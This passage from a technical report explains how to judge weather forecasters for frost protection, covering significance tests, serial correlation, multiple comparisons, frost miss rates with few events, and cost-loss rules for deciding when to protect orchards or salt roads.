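Forecasters of yes-or-no events are also hard to tell apart. *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, published in the forecasting platform Metaculus's journal, used a simulation to compare a perfect forecaster, who knew the true probability of every event, with others whose probabilities contained random noise. With 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, a paired t-test found a significant difference less than half the time. In a contest of 50 questions, the noisiest forecaster beat the perfect one 8% of the time, and a forecaster with half as much noise did so 24% of the time. When a reader asked whether a difference that 100 questions cannot reveal matters, the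 reply was that being consistently wrong by about ten percentage points would matter, and that standard tests have trouble detecting even that. The simulation treated all the questions as independent, which frosts on successive nights often are not.

### When wins come in runs

These figures are for independent nights, and correlation between nights means that the same number of nights provides less evidence. If A forecasts one type of weather better than B, A may win every night while that weather lasts. If wins on successive nights have a correlation of 0.3, a sign test at the 5% level on a long record would find a difference between equally good forecasters about 15% of the time.

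DelSole and Tippett faced this problem with monthly forecasts of sea temperature in the tropical Pacific, where some errors were still correlated after a year. They tried using only widely spaced months, removing the correlation with a statistical model, and requiring smaller p-values. None of these methods fully solved the problem, and they gave different verdicts. So they applied the sign test unchanged and redefined what it tests. A significant result means only that the wins do not look like independent tosses of a fair coin, either because one forecaster is better or because wins come in runs.

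DelSole and Tippett argue that this is still useful, because if A's recent wins are part of a run, A is also likely to do better tomorrow. Someone who combines two forecasts should then give A more weight, although DelSole and Tippett don't say how much. The argument works for a grower who can change the weights during the season, but it is weaker for one choosing a forecaster for next spring, because a run of wins in April may be little guide to the following year.

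Their plot of the wins helps to show runs. The line goes up one step when A is closer and down one step when B is closer. If the forecasters are equally good and the nights are independent, the line has about a 95% chance of being within 1.96√n steps of zero after n nights, or about 11 steps after 30 nights. A steady climb suggests that A has a lasting advantage, whereas a climb confined to one week suggests a spell of weather that suited A. A lasting change of slope can reveal a change in one of the forecasting systems. In the Pacific data, the line for one American model turned downwards around 2000, after its developers began feeding it new satellite data in late 1998.

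### An upgrade that changed nothing

Weather services have to detect much smaller differences than growers do, because most changes to a forecasting model improve it only slightly. Geer (2015), in *Significance of changes in medium-range forecast scores*, tested how well they can do so at ECMWF. Geer ran the centre's system over the same period, January 2011 to July 2013, in three versions:

- a control version;
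- a version without one of the seven satellite instruments of a type that measures air temperature;
- a "noise" version that was scientifically identical to the control but divided the work among a different number of computer processes.

In the noise version, the computer added some numbers in a different order, which changed the rounding. These tiny differences made the forecasts drift apart as the simulated weather evolved, although neither version was better. Geer could therefore see how large a difference chance alone produces.

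Each version produced 1,885 forecasts, two a day. For each forecast, Geer calculated the RMSE, over the northern hemisphere outside the tropics, of the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hPa, roughly 5.5 km up. For forecasts five days ahead, this error ranged from about 20 m in summer to 65 m in winter. The errors of forecasts made a day apart had a correlation of 0.6, because some weather patterns are harder to predict than others. The paired differences between two versions had a day-to-day correlation of only 0.07. Pairing removed the seasonal variation and nearly all of the serial correlation, so confidence intervals for daily forecasts needed to be only 7% wider than those from an ordinary t-test.

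Removing the instrument raised the five-day error by 0.18 m, or about 0.5%, which was clearly significant over the whole period. But the paired differences had a standard deviation of 1.77 m, about ten times the effect, so shorter tests were unreliable. Geer divided the record into 31 month-long blocks of 60 forecasts. In 9 of them, the version without the instrument looked at least as good as the control. In one block, the noise version's average error was 0.7 m (about 2%) higher than the control's, entirely because of rounding.

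With 60 forecasts, a change has to exceed about 1% to be significant. Geer also worked out how many daily forecasts it would take for smaller and larger changes to reach significance:

| Change in five-day error | Daily forecasts needed |
|---|---|
| 2% | 23 |
| 1% | 84 |
| 0.5% | 327 |
| 0.25% | 1,301 |

At these points, a measured change of that size just becomes significant. A real change of the same size would have only about an even chance of being detected, and raising that chance to 80% would take roughly twice as many forecasts.

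These figures come from averages over much of a hemisphere, so they are far too optimistic for a single thermometer. Local errors largely cancel over such an area, so the paired differences scattered by only about 5% of the average score. For the two forecasters in the earlier table with a correlation of 0.8, the scatter at one site is nearly 50% of the MAE. A 1% difference between them, about 0.01 °C, would take nearly 9,000 nights, rather than 84, to reach significance. The low serial correlation may not hold at one site either, because Geer compared versions of one system. Two rival forecasters can have different local biases, and the difference between their scores may persist for as long as the weather favours one of those biases.

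### Rival forecasts for one station

*Quality of Weather Forecasts* (Mailier, Jolliffe and Stephenson, 2006) describes two comparisons much closer to the grower's. Both used forecasts of daily average temperature at an unnamed station, with the providers' names withheld.

In the first comparison, five providers supplied seven sets of forecasts for October 2003 to March 2004, five from single model runs and two from averages of 51-member ensembles. One of the most expensive products failed the acceptance test because its forecasts were much too cold and followed day-to-day changes poorly. Another failed because of large errors, even though its bias was small. One single-run forecast was the most accurate for the first four days, and the two ensemble averages were the most accurate beyond day five. Mailier and colleagues point out that the small differences among these three may not have been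 significant, since nobody had calculated intervals.

Large faults can show up without a formal test. In a similar comparison of wind forecasts, one provider's speeds averaged about half the observed values because the provider had confused knots with metres per second.

The second comparison was between two sets of forecasts, "blue" and "red", for up to ten days ahead. In December 2004, with 31 pairs for each lead time, blue had the lower MAE at every lead time. Mailier and colleagues bootstrapped a 95% interval for each MAE. The two sets' intervals were separate for the first four days and overlapped after that. With all 182 pairs from October to March, the intervals were narrower and showed blue ahead for the first half of the ten days. Both sets had lower MAEs over the six months than in December alone, apparently because December was harder to forecast. Scoring red in December and blue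 over all six months would therefore have been unfair to red.

Overlapping intervals are weak evidence that two forecasters are equally good. For day seven, the two separate intervals overlapped considerably, yet the paired differences favoured blue. A Wilcoxon test on those differences was significant at the 5% level, and the 95% interval for their average was entirely above zero. From day eight onwards, neither the separate intervals nor the paired analysis showed a significant difference.

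The day-seven result is still the least secure of the seven. Its p-value was above 0.01, and the test was one-sided, checking only whether blue was better. The bootstrap apparently resampled single days, which would ignore any serial correlation. Mailier and colleagues also tested ten lead times, which made it more likely that at least one would look significant by chance.

### Choosing the best of many

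Growers can now compare a dozen models on a free website, but the model with the lowest MAE will rank first partly by luck. Suppose seven forecasters are equally good, each with a long-run MAE of 1.2 °C, and their absolute errors have a correlation of 0.8. After 30 nights, the leader's MAE will typically be about 0.1 °C below the group's average and 0.2 °C below that of the last-placed forecaster. After ten nights, the gaps will be about 0.17 and 0.35 °C. Because the forecasters are equally good, the leader's expected MAE next spring is the same as the others'.

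Significance tests do not remove this problem if the grower runs many of them. Seven forecasters make 21 pairs, and with a 5% threshold for each pair, there is a more than 40% chance that at least one pair will seem to differ when none does. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, so each pair needs a p-value below 0.0024. In a sign test, the winner then needs 24 wins out of 30 instead of 21, or ten out of ten. The day-seven result in the comparison by Mailier and colleagues would have failed this correction, because allowing for ten lead times requires a p-value below 0.005.

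Geer found the same problem at ECMWF. When Geer split the noise version's record into eight blocks of 230 forecasts, an ordinary t-test gave at least one "significant" difference from the control in five of them. After widening the intervals for serial correlation, only one block still had a significant difference. Geer estimated that each experiment amounts to about four independent tests, one for each hemisphere at each of two lead times, medium and long. A scientist who compares one experiment with the control therefore has a 19% chance of at least one false result. The chance rises to 34% with two experiments and 46% with three.

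Scores at neighbouring lead times tend to rise and fall together, so they are not separate evidence. In the noise version, an apparent improvement could last three or four forecast days in a row. Geer also recalls an experiment with 360 forecasts that scientists had to repeat because of a software fault. In the repeat, a significant effect at day seven moved from the northern hemisphere to the southern.

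Comparing forecasters in pairs may not produce a clear ranking either. In DelSole and Tippett's comparison of Pacific forecasts, one model was not significantly different from a second, nor the second from a third, but the first was significantly better than the third. A grower may have to accept a group of adequate forecasters rather than identify a single best one.

Pohle and colleagues offer a way to show many comparisons at once. An ordinary 90% interval for one skill score extends 1.64 standard errors either side of the estimate. If a chart shows such intervals for 31 lead times, at least one is likely to miss its long-run value. A simultaneous band is wide enough to contain all 31 long-run values in 90% of repetitions. The Bonferroni version extends about 2.9 standard errors each way, so it is only about 1.8 times as wide as the ordinary interval. The sup-t version is narrower because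 it uses the correlations between the scores. Pohle and colleagues prefer the Bonferroni version for weather and other time series, because its extra width partly offsets the tendency to underestimate the variance.

They tested the bands on forecasts of temperature 2 m above the ground across Europe in 2022, up to 186 hours ahead. Pangu-Weather, an AI model, gives a single temperature, so they used two methods to turn it into a probability forecast. One method, EasyUQ, learned from past forecasts and observations at each grid point. The other added random noise to the model's starting conditions. They compared the results with ECMWF's physical ensemble, using the CRPS averaged over the whole area.

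With EasyUQ, Pangu-Weather was significantly better than the ensemble up to about 100 hours ahead, and significantly worse beyond about 150 hours. In between, the band included zero. With added noise, Pangu-Weather was competitive only in the first 24 hours and never significantly better. The ensemble seems to have had no local correction like EasyUQ's, so some of EasyUQ's advantage may come from that correction and not from the AI model.

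A European average does not show which forecast is best in one orchard. Pohle and colleagues also mapped the skill scores at 35,200 grid points and found large differences between places, with the AI model's biggest gains near coasts and in mountains. But they had only one year of forecasts, and their simulations had covered no more than 400 scores at once. They warn that the guarantees behind the bands do not apply to so many points, and they treat the map as exploratory. A grower who uses such a map to pick the model with the best score at the orchard is relying on a single year's results there. Comparing the models at the orchard the following spring would be a fairer test.

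## Why a few seasons hold too few frosts

Growers may care less about how many degrees a forecast is off than about whether it correctly predicts if the temperature will fall to a damaging level. Counting right and wrong frost forecasts measures this more directly than the MAE does. But a spring of 90 nights may have fewer than ten frosts, and only those nights can be used to estimate how often the forecaster misses a frost.

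### Frost or no frost

To score frost forecasts, the grower chooses a threshold and sorts each night by whether the forecast and the observation reached it. With FAO's threshold of 0 °C, the invented ten-night record gives this two-by-two table:

| | Frost observed | No frost observed |
|---|---|---|
| Frost forecast | 2 hits (nights 4 and 8) | 0 false alarms |
| No frost forecast | 2 misses (nights 3 and 7) | 6 correct negatives |

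Four common measures come from these counts:

| Measure | Formula | Invented record |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | misses / observed frosts | 2/4 = 50% |
| False alarm rate | false alarms / nights without frost | 0/6 = 0% |
| Percent correct | (hits + correct negatives) / all nights | 8/10 = 80% |
| Peirce skill score | 1 − miss rate − false alarm rate | 0.50 |

The Peirce skill score is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for a forecaster who always or never predicts frost. The false alarm rate is easy to confuse with the false alarm ratio, which is the share of frost forecasts that were wrong. The CAWCR guide has an example with a made-up year of rain forecasts, in which 38 were false alarms. Those were 15% of the 260 dry days (the rate) but 32% of the 120 rain forecasts (the ratio).

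The results depend heavily on the threshold. At −2 °C, the invented record has one frost, on night 8, which the forecaster missed, so the miss rate is 100% even though percent correct rises to 90%. Small shifts in the forecasts also change the results. If every forecast had been 1 °C lower, the record at 0 °C would have four hits and no misses or false alarms, but only testing on new nights could establish whether this adjustment works.

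Percent correct is a poor guide when frosts are rare. Suppose four forecasters cover the same 90 nights, three of which have frost:

| Forecaster | Misses | False alarms | Percent correct | Peirce skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0 | 10 | 89% | 0.89 |
| Sparing | 1 | 0 | 99% | 0.67 |
| Never predicts frost | 3 | 0 | 97% | 0 |
| Always predicts frost | 0 | 87 | 3% | 0 |

The forecaster who never predicts frost has a higher percent correct than the cautious one. The Peirce skill score ranks the cautious forecaster first, even though 10 of their 13 frost warnings were wrong. The CAWCR guide notes that this score depends mostly on the hit rate when events are rare. Here, a single missed frost lowers the score by 0.33, as much as 29 false alarms would.

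Combining nights from different parts of the season can also inflate the score. Suppose frost occurs on nine of 30 nights in March and on none of 30 nights in May. Someone who predicts frost every night in March and never in May gets a Peirce skill score of 0.59 without looking at the weather.

### How precision depends on the number of frosts

A 95% interval for the miss rate, known as the Wilson interval, runs between

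[m + z²/2n ± z√(m(1 − m)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where m is the miss rate in the record, n is the number of frosts and z is 1.96. The number of nights without frost does not appear in the formula. For two misses in four frosts, the interval is 0.15 to 0.85, so the long-run miss rate could be anywhere from about one frost in seven to six in seven. The next table shows how the interval narrows as frosts accumulate.

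| Frosts in the record | 95% interval if the forecaster missed 20% | Highest plausible miss rate if the forecaster missed none |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4–62% | 45% |
| 10 | 6–51% | 26% |
| 20 | 8–42% | 14% |
| 50 | 11–33% | 6% |
| 100 | 13–29% | 3% |

The last column gives a one-sided 95% upper limit on the long-run miss rate. If that rate is m, the chance of n frosts without a miss is (1 − m)ⁿ. For ten frosts, this chance falls to 5% when m is 26%, so a forecaster who has missed none of ten could still miss one in four in the long run.

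Showing that the miss rate is below 5% takes 59 frosts without a miss, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. With one miss, it takes 93 frosts. Collecting 59 frosts takes more than six springs at nine frosts a spring, and nearly twenty at three a spring. Good forecasters will often fail this test, because one who misses only 2% of frosts in the long run has just a 30% chance of getting through 59 without a miss.

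Bad forecasters are much easier to expose. If a provider claims to miss 5% of frosts and then misses three of the first five, the claim is very doubtful, because a forecaster that good would do so badly in only about one in 860 such records. It would miss two or more of four frosts, as in the invented record, only 1.4% of the time. With 16 frosts, a test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting that a forecaster who claims to miss 5% really misses 25%.

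A miss rate of 5% is also a demanding standard. The National Weather Service office in Melbourne, Florida, publishes a "Protective Assessment" of cold risk that is meant to capture about three of every four events, which is a miss rate of about 25%.

Frost-free nights help measure the false alarm rate, but they add little to the precision of the Peirce skill score. For 10 frosts and 80 frost-free nights, with a miss rate of 20% and a false alarm rate of 5%, the score's standard error is about 0.129. Doubling the number of frosts reduces it to 0.093, compared with 0.128 for doubling the number of frost-free nights.

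### Why frosts in one spell count for less

All these calculations assume that each frost is a separate test, but frosts often come in spells. *Economic Consequences of Improved Temperature Forecasts* (1977), a report by ECON, Inc. for NASA on Florida citrus growers, describes a typical two-night freeze. Cold wind arrives on the first night but rarely does serious damage. Cold air keeps moving south the next day, and the wind usually drops soon after sunset. The coldest air then settles in low ground, and the second night does the most harm. On the third day, the wind usually starts to bring warmer air from the ocean.

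A forecaster who misjudges a cold air mass may miss several frosts in the same cold spell for the same reason. The effective number of frosts is the actual number divided by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of frosts in each spell and ρ is the correlation between misses in the same spell. Twelve frosts in four spells of three, with a correlation of 0.5, count as about six. If the forecaster missed none, the highest plausible miss rate rises from 22% to about 39%. If the forecaster always catches or misses a whole spell, the record has only four independent tests, and the highest plausible miss rate is 53%.

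Three misses in five frosts are also weaker evidence against a forecaster if all three came from the same cold spell. A grower should therefore record the number of cold spells as well as the number of frosts, and note which misses occurred in the same spell.

### Seasons that differ

The number of frosts varies more from year to year than it would if frosts occurred independently. National Weather Service (2025) figures for Jacksonville, Florida, cover ten winters between 1971–72 and 2022–23 with a weak La Niña, a mild cooling of the tropical Pacific. Those winters averaged 17 freezes and ranged from 5 to 30. The standard deviation was nearly 10, whereas it would be about 4 if freezes were independent and equally likely every winter.

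The amount of evidence from two winters can therefore vary widely. Jacksonville had 17 hard freezes (26 °F, or −3.3 °C, or lower) over the winters of 1983–84 and 1984–85, but only three over those of 2016–17 and 2017–18. All four were weak La Niña winters, so a grower could not have predicted the difference from the state of the Pacific.

The most damaging freezes are rarer still. ECON, Inc. lists seven seasons between 1939–40 and 1976–77 in which freezes affected Florida's citrus crop, spaced one to eleven years apart. About 70% of the possible two-season records in that period would have included none of them. But according to the trade magazine Citrus Industry (2019), three of the worst citrus freezes in the state's history came within about six years, at Christmas 1983, in January 1985 and at Christmas 1989.

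Seasons also differ in their mix of windy freezes and radiation frosts. Radiation frosts form on calm nights, when a difference in elevation of only 4 to 5 feet (1.2 to 1.5 m) can change the temperature by 2 to 5 °F (1.1 to 2.8 °C). Two springs of windy freezes would therefore be little evidence of how well a forecaster predicts radiation frosts.

Mason describes a more extreme version of this problem in *Seasonal and longer-range forecasts*. Most seasonal forecasting began in the 1990s or later, so few track records were longer than about two decades when the chapter appeared, and forecasters rarely issue such forecasts more than once a month. A few unusual years can therefore dominate the score. For example, forecasts of January–March rainfall at Kalbarri in Western Australia had a correlation of 0.39 with the observations over 30 years, but only 0.08 without the three wettest years, which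 accounted for more than half the total variance. Similarly, one cold spell may determine a frost forecaster's miss rate over two springs.

### Forecasts that change between seasons

The forecasting system may also change during the wait for more frosts. Mason points out that when developers revise a model, a long record shows its average quality over the period, which may differ from the quality of its next forecasts. The six or seven springs needed to collect 59 frosts could easily include several versions of the model. If the newer versions are better, the full record makes the current forecasts look worse than they are. Including the older seasons can also hide a local warm bias introduced by an upgrade.

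A grower has to choose between a long record that mixes versions of the forecaster and a short one with few frosts. The grower can note the date of each upgrade and compare the errors from all nights before and after it. A shift in the bias may show up within one spring, but a change in the miss rate probably won't. Hindcasts avoid mixing versions but have their own limits.

### A paid forecast checked over two winters

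England (2013), in *Evaluation of Freeze Forecasts during a Two-year Period*, checked the forecasts of Central Florida Weather Watch, a service for fruit growers that charged an annual fee. A retired National Weather Service meteorologist made the forecasts, and growers received them by email and recorded telephone message. England compared them with the lows at selected automated weather stations near participating growers in the freeze seasons of 2011–12 and 2012–13.

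The comparison used a scale from National Weather Service meteorologists. An error of up to 2 °F (1.1 °C) was a "hit", one of up to 4 °F (2.2 °C) was within tolerance, and one of 5 °F (2.8 °C) was a "bust". A hit on this scale can be a miss in the two-by-two table. If the forecast is 29 °F and the temperature falls to 27 °F, the error is small enough for a hit, but the forecast missed a frost for a citrus grower whose threshold is 28 °F (−2.2 °C). The direction of the error also doesn't affect the score, so a forecaster who is always 2 °F too warm gets the same perfect score as one who is always 2 °F too cold.

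A two-winter check of this kind can reveal a seriously inaccurate service, but it is much less able to show that busts are rare. Barnett, Martsolf and Crosby (1980) say in *Satellite Temperature Monitoring and Prediction System* that cold threatens Florida citrus about twelve times each winter, which suggests about 24 relevant nights in two winters. If two of those 24 forecasts were busts, the 95% interval for the long-run share of busts would be 2 to 26%. Using several stations gives more forecast-observation pairs, but a misjudged cold front affects the forecasts for all the stations. With five stations and a correlation of 0.8 between their errors, the 120 pairs would provide only about as much information as 29 independent pairs.

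England's two seasons had different weather. The first included a freeze, and *Observations of the February 2012 Freeze* (England, 2012) examines its effect on blueberries. The second had a record-warm January and then a late freeze on 4 March (*Record highs in January, record lows in March have Florida growers wondering*, The Produce News, 2013). That variety makes the check fairer than two similar winters would, but one winter of each kind is not enough to show whether the forecaster predicts early and late freezes equally well.

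To tell whether a paid forecast is better than a free one, the grower has to compare both with the observed lows on the same nights.

### An experiment with one season on each side

The ECON, Inc. report describes a much larger study to measure what growers would gain from better forecasts. NASA planned to give forecasters in Florida hourly temperature maps from a weather satellite, along with a new prediction model. In the winter of 1976–77, before the new system arrived, 52 growers recorded what they did and what they lost in 245 groves. The same growers were to repeat this in 1977–78 and 1978–79 with the improved forecasts.

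The study compared different winters. Comparing growers who had the new forecasts with growers who had the old ones in the same winter would have been better, but the National Weather Service gave its forecasts to everyone, so Florida could not have two separate groups. Growers, forecasters and university staff doubted that a control group in another state would be credible.

Growers filed about 2,150 nightly reports, which were due whenever the forecast minimum was 28 °F or lower, or when they paid for protection. ECON sorted the nights into 16 types according to whether frost came, whether the service had forecast it, whether the grower believed the forecast and what the grower did. ECON could therefore separate losses caused by a bad forecast from those with other causes, such as a broken wind machine.

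The control winter included what ECON called "one of the major freezes of the century". Snow fell in Miami for the first time on record, and the groves in the sample lost fruit on four consecutive nights, 17 to 20 January. Simply comparing that winter with a milder one would have made almost any new forecast look valuable.

ECON planned to correct for this in three steps:

1. Give each night in each grove a severity score, based on how far the temperature fell below 28 °F and for how long.
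2. For each season, estimate how costs and losses rise with severity.
3. Apply both relationships to an average winter, constructed from 30 years of temperature records, and take the difference as the benefit of the better forecasts.

The correction works only if both sides include nights of similar severity. In the control season, the estimate for severe nights depended on one cold wave. If a major freeze occurs about once every five years, as Barnett and colleagues estimated, there was a 64% chance that neither test winter would have one. ECON would then have had to guess how growers with the new forecasts would cope in the conditions that cause the greatest losses.

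The correction also could not remove every other difference between the winters. Fuel prices were rising, so growers were already using heaters less, and the January freeze may have made them more cautious the following year. Suppose a season's costs and losses, even after correction for severity, typically vary by 30% for reasons unrelated to the forecasts. The difference between one control winter and the average of two test winters then has a standard error of 37%, and the forecasts would have to change costs and losses by more than 70% to produce a significant result. Adding more groves would not help, because they would all share the same winters.

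ECON recognized some of these limits. It wanted at least two test winters, partly because frost was uncertain and partly because growers and forecasters would still be learning during the first. It left out possible gains from better marketing decisions because of what it called "the sampling problem", and it drew no conclusions from the control season alone about the size of the benefits.

The planned test winters would also have measured a forecasting system that was unfinished and still changing. After three winters of experimental use, Barnett and colleagues described it as a supplement to the usual methods and said that one of its prediction models needed more work. Its developers had recently automated the ground stations and changed how they received the satellite data. Martsolf (1981), in *A Satellite Frost Forecasting System for Florida*, wrote that the system had "evolved appreciably"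 since the first computer arrived in July 1977.

The design could still show how growers respond to forecasts and what protection costs on nights of moderate frost. A better way to test whether the new forecasts were more accurate would have been to save an old-style forecast alongside each new one and compare the two on the same nights. This would have removed the difference between winters from the comparison, though it would not have measured the effect on growers' decisions.

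### The trap in scoring only cold nights

Judging forecasters only on the coldest nights, which is tempting when frosts are scarce, rewards exaggeration, as with the simulated "extremist". Lerch and colleagues call this problem the forecaster's dilemma.

Even a slight exaggeration can pay off. Suppose the minima have a standard deviation of 2.5 °C and an ideal forecaster can predict 85% of their variance. On the coldest 5% of nights, that forecaster will be about 0.8 °C too warm on average. A rival who copies the forecasts and subtracts 0.8 °C from each will look better on those nights and worse overall:

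| Forecaster | RMSE, all nights | RMSE, coldest 5% of nights |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1.0 °C | 1.2 °C |
| Ideal minus 0.8 °C | 1.3 °C | 0.9 °C |

The less predictable the weather, the more exaggeration this kind of scoring rewards. That makes it especially misleading for forecasts several days ahead.

The same trap has affected comparisons of AI and physical weather models. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, tested three AI models and ECMWF's physical model on forecasts from 2022, at lead times of one to ten days. They defined a cold record as a temperature below anything in the 1979–2017 data for that place and month. When they scored only the records that occurred, the physical model generally came out best. With a score that also penalized false alarms, the AI models did better at longer lead times. The counts for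 cold records explain why:

| Model | Miss rate | False alarm ratio | Records forecast per record observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF physical model | 49% | 46% | 0.95 |
| Aurora (AI) | 65% | 22% | 0.45 |
| GraphCast (AI) | 70% | 37% | 0.48 |
| Pangu-Weather (AI) | 94% | 43% | 0.10 |

The AI models predicted too few cold records, probably because their training rewards forecasts close to the average of the possible outcomes. The physical model predicted about the right number but had more false alarms than Aurora or GraphCast. After adjusting for how often each model predicted extremes, Biegert and colleagues found that all four models' forecasts contained similar information about extremes, with Pangu-Weather somewhat behind. A grower might therefore get useful warnings from an AI forecast by acting at a higher forecast temperature. But the test covered record cold across the world's land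 areas, so it doesn't show how much higher that temperature should be for one orchard.

The score that favoured the AI models penalises false alarms more than misses. If the forecast is 1 °C below the threshold and the temperature stays 1 °C above it, the penalty is 3. If the forecast is 1 °C above the threshold and the temperature falls 1 °C below it, the penalty is only 1. Someone who fears a missed frost more than a false alarm would want the larger penalty on misses.

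A safer way to focus on cold nights is to select them by the forecast. To compare two forecasters, a grower could use every night on which either predicted 2 °C or lower. False alarms on mild nights then count against a forecaster who always predicts frost. This selection leaves out frosts on nights when both forecasts were above 2 °C, so the grower should still count misses and false alarms over the whole record.

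For probability forecasts, a weighted CRPS can focus on temperatures beyond a threshold without rewarding exaggeration. In a simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the ordinary CRPS on extreme cases alone gave the "extremist" a better score than the ideal forecaster, 0.79 against 0.96. The weighted version, averaged over all cases, gave the extremist 0.575 and the ideal forecaster 0.018. But it gave 0.019 to a forecaster who always issued the long-term distribution, so telling that forecaster from the ideal one could require a very long record. When Lerch and colleagues simulated tests with only about five observations expected beyond the threshold, weighted scores were generally no better than ordinary ones at detecting which forecaster was right.

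## When a forecast is accurate enough for frost protection

A forecaster who misses one frost in ten may be good enough for one grower and far too unreliable for another. It depends mostly on how much each grower loses when a frost isn't forecast and how much a night of protection costs them.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose that protecting an orchard for one night costs C, and that protection would prevent a loss of L if a damaging frost came. A grower who protects pays C whatever happens. A grower who doesn't protect loses L with probability p, which is pL on average. Protecting is cheaper on average when pL is greater than C, or in other words when

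p > C/L

C/L is the cost-loss ratio. C includes only the extra spending that night, such as fuel, water and labour. It excludes the price of a wind machine the grower already owns, because that does not affect the night's decision.

In 2013, Michigan State University put the cost of a frost-protection helicopter at $700 to $1,600 an hour, for four to seven hours a night. A grower who pays $1,000 an hour for five hours to cover 40 acres spends $125 an acre. If an unprotected frost would cost $2,500 an acre, the cost-loss ratio is 0.05, and the grower should hire the helicopter whenever the chance of damage is above 5%. When the chance is just above 5%, about 19 flights in 20 will turn out to be unnecessary, but all the flights together will still cost slightly less than the damage they prevent.

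A plain forecast of "frost" or "no frost" suits only some growers, because the forecaster has to choose how likely frost must be before issuing a warning. Wilks, in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*, illustrates this with invented forecasts of bad weather that occurs 30% of the time. For a user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1, always protecting costs 10% of the potential loss L per occasion. If the forecaster warns only when bad weather is at least 50% likely, following the warnings costs 11.8% of L, calculated from Wilks's figures, which is more than always protecting. The same user could reduce the cost to 7.1% of L by using the forecaster's probabilities instead. Wilks adds that some users will always do better without yes-or-no forecasts unless those forecasts are perfect.

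### The forecast temperature at which to act

Most growers get a forecast temperature and not a probability of damage. They can convert one into the other if they know the forecaster's bias (b), the standard deviation of the errors (s) and the crop's critical temperature (T). If the errors are normally distributed and the forecast is f, the minimum will be around f − b, with a scatter of s. The probability that it reaches the critical temperature is

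p = Φ((T − f + b) / s)

where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. Setting p equal to C/L and solving for f gives the highest forecast at which the grower should protect:

action temperature = T + b + k × s

The safety margin is b + k × s, where k is the number of standard deviations that leaves a share equal to the cost-loss ratio, C/L, in the tail of the distribution. The value of k is 0 for a ratio of 0.5, 0.84 for 0.2, 1.64 for 0.05 and 2.33 for 0.01. If the record has enough nights with forecasts near the critical temperature, b and s should come from those nights.

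Apples in bloom have a critical temperature of −2.2 °C, and the forecaster in the invented ten-night record had a bias of +0.5 °C and a spread of 1.2 °C. For the grower with a cost-loss ratio of 0.05, the action temperature is −2.2 + 0.5 + 1.64 × 1.2 = +0.3 °C. The grower should protect the blossoms when the forecast minimum is at or below this temperature, which is 2.5 °C above the critical temperature.

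The spread estimated from ten nights is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.83 to 2.19 °C. The table shows the action temperature at both ends of that interval. The last column allows for uncertainty in both the bias and the spread by replacing the normal distribution with the wider t-distribution for ten nights.

| Cost-loss ratio | Spread 0.83 °C | Spread 1.20 °C | Spread 2.19 °C | Allowing for the uncertainty |
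|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | +0.2 °C | +1.1 °C | +3.4 °C | +1.9 °C |
| 0.05 | −0.3 °C | +0.3 °C | +1.9 °C | +0.6 °C |
| 0.2 | −1.0 °C | −0.7 °C | +0.1 °C | −0.6 °C |
| 0.5 | −1.7 °C | −1.7 °C | −1.7 °C | −1.7 °C |

A grower with a low cost-loss ratio needs to know the spread much more accurately than one with a high ratio. If the spread is really 2.19 °C and the grower protects only when the forecast is +0.3 °C or lower, a forecast just above that temperature carries an 18% chance of damage instead of 5%.

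The formula can also fail for a forecaster like the one described earlier, who is 6 °C too high or too low on one night in twenty. Because 2.5% of the forecasts are 6 °C too warm, a grower with a cost-loss ratio of 0.01 should protect whenever the forecast is within 6 °C of the critical temperature. A normal distribution with the same overall spread, 1.8 °C, would give a margin of only 4.2 °C.

The critical temperature is uncertain too. *Protecting Stone Fruit Flower Buds from Winter Freeze Damage*, by Willett, Proebsting and Redman, reports that critical temperatures for peach, apricot and cherry buds in the Yakima Valley change rapidly during winter. If a grower's estimate of the critical temperature is typically off by 1 °C, independently of the forecast's error, the combined spread is √(1.2² + 1.0²) = 1.56 °C. With a cost-loss ratio of 0.05, that raises the action temperature by another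 0.6 °C.

### One winter on the M62

Highway engineers face a similar decision when they choose whether to salt a road. Thornes and Stephenson (2001), in *How to judge the quality and value of weather forecast products*, studied Met Office forecasts for one site at High Eggborough, on the M62 motorway between Leeds and Hull. They counted a frost whenever the road surface fell to 0 °C or below, wet or dry. In the winter of 1995/96, the surface fell to 5 °C or below on 77 nights, and they scored only those:

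| | Frost observed | No frost observed |
|---|---|---|
| Frost forecast | 29 hits | 6 false alarms |
| No frost forecast | 4 misses | 38 correct negatives |

The miss rate was 12%, the false alarm rate 14% and the Peirce skill score 0.74. To put a value on the forecasts, Thornes and Stephenson assumed that a night's salting cost the local authority £20,000. They also assumed that failing to salt on a frosty night cost £160,000, based on an estimate that winter road maintenance brings benefits worth eight times its cost. The cost-loss ratio was therefore 0.125. The winter's bill under four policies would have been:

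- £0.66 million with perfect forecasts (33 nights of salting);
- £1.34 million with the actual forecasts (35 nights of salting and four misses);
- £1.54 million for salting on all 77 nights;
- £5.28 million for never salting.

Their value index is the share of the possible saving that the forecasts achieved:

V = (cost without forecasts − cost with forecasts) / (cost without forecasts − cost with perfect forecasts)

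The cheapest policy without forecasts was to salt on all 77 nights, so V = (1.54 − 1.34) / (1.54 − 0.66) = 0.23. The forecasts were right on 87% of nights but saved less than a quarter as much as perfect forecasts would have. The four misses cost £640,000 and the six false alarms £120,000.

Yes-or-no forecasts are worth following if the cost-loss ratio is above the share of "no frost" forecasts followed by frost and below the share of "frost" forecasts followed by frost. At High Eggborough these shares were 4 in 42 (9.5%) and 29 in 35 (83%). The authority's ratio of 12.5% was only just inside that range.

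Thornes and Stephenson found that the forecasts had skill at the 99.9% confidence level. They didn't calculate an interval for the value index, V, so the one given here is this report's own. With four misses in 33 frosts, the 95% interval for the miss rate is about 0.05 to 0.27. If the false alarms stay at six, V is (38 − 7 × misses) / 44, and it runs from about +0.61 at the low end of the interval to −0.57 at the high end. Five misses would have cut V to 0.07, and six would have cut it to −0.09, at which point salting on all 77 nights would have been cheaper. One winter was therefore enough to show that the forecasts had skill, but not that they saved money. The interval assumes that the frosts were independent, so it is too narrow if misses came in spells.

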